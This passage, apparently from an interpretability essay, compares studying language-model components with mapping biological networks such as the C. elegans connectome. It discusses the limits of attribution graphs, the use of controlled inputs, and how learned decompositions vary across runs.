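The wiring diagram can also omit important interactions. Neurons in *C. elegans* also communicate through chemicals that spread outside their direct connections, and researchers have had to map this signaling separately. Attribution graphs that hold attention fixed similarly leave out some interactions. Betzel and colleagues add that complete maps exist for only a few individuals of each species, so nobody knows how typical the communities found in those maps are.

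### Where the analogy breaks down

Several of these obstacles are much smaller in artificial networks. A researcher can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and remove any combination of parts without damaging the rest. They can also train the model again from different random seeds to see which groups appear in only one copy, whereas mapping a new connectome takes years.

The greatest advantage of working with language models may be control over the inputs. A biologist who suspects that two genes are correlated because of cell composition usually has to estimate the composition and correct for it statistically. A researcher studying a language model can write some texts with brackets but no Greek letters, and others with Greek letters but no brackets. If two parts of the model still work together when their usual triggers appear separately, a shared topic can't be the reason.

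Biologists also have an easier problem because genes and neurons are physical units that exist whether or not anyone clusters them. The features and subcomponents of a language model come from a learned decomposition, and a second run may not return the same ones, as the weak match between VPD runs showed. When groupings differ across runs, researchers therefore have to work out whether the groups changed or the parts did. One way to separate the two is to repeat the clustering with the decomposition held fixed, and then to repeat both.

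Biologists also have evidence from outside the network, such as inherited diseases and the effects of existing drugs. Language models have few equivalents, so most evidence about a proposed mechanism has to come from interventions on the same model. This makes it especially important to choose those interventions before seeing the groups.
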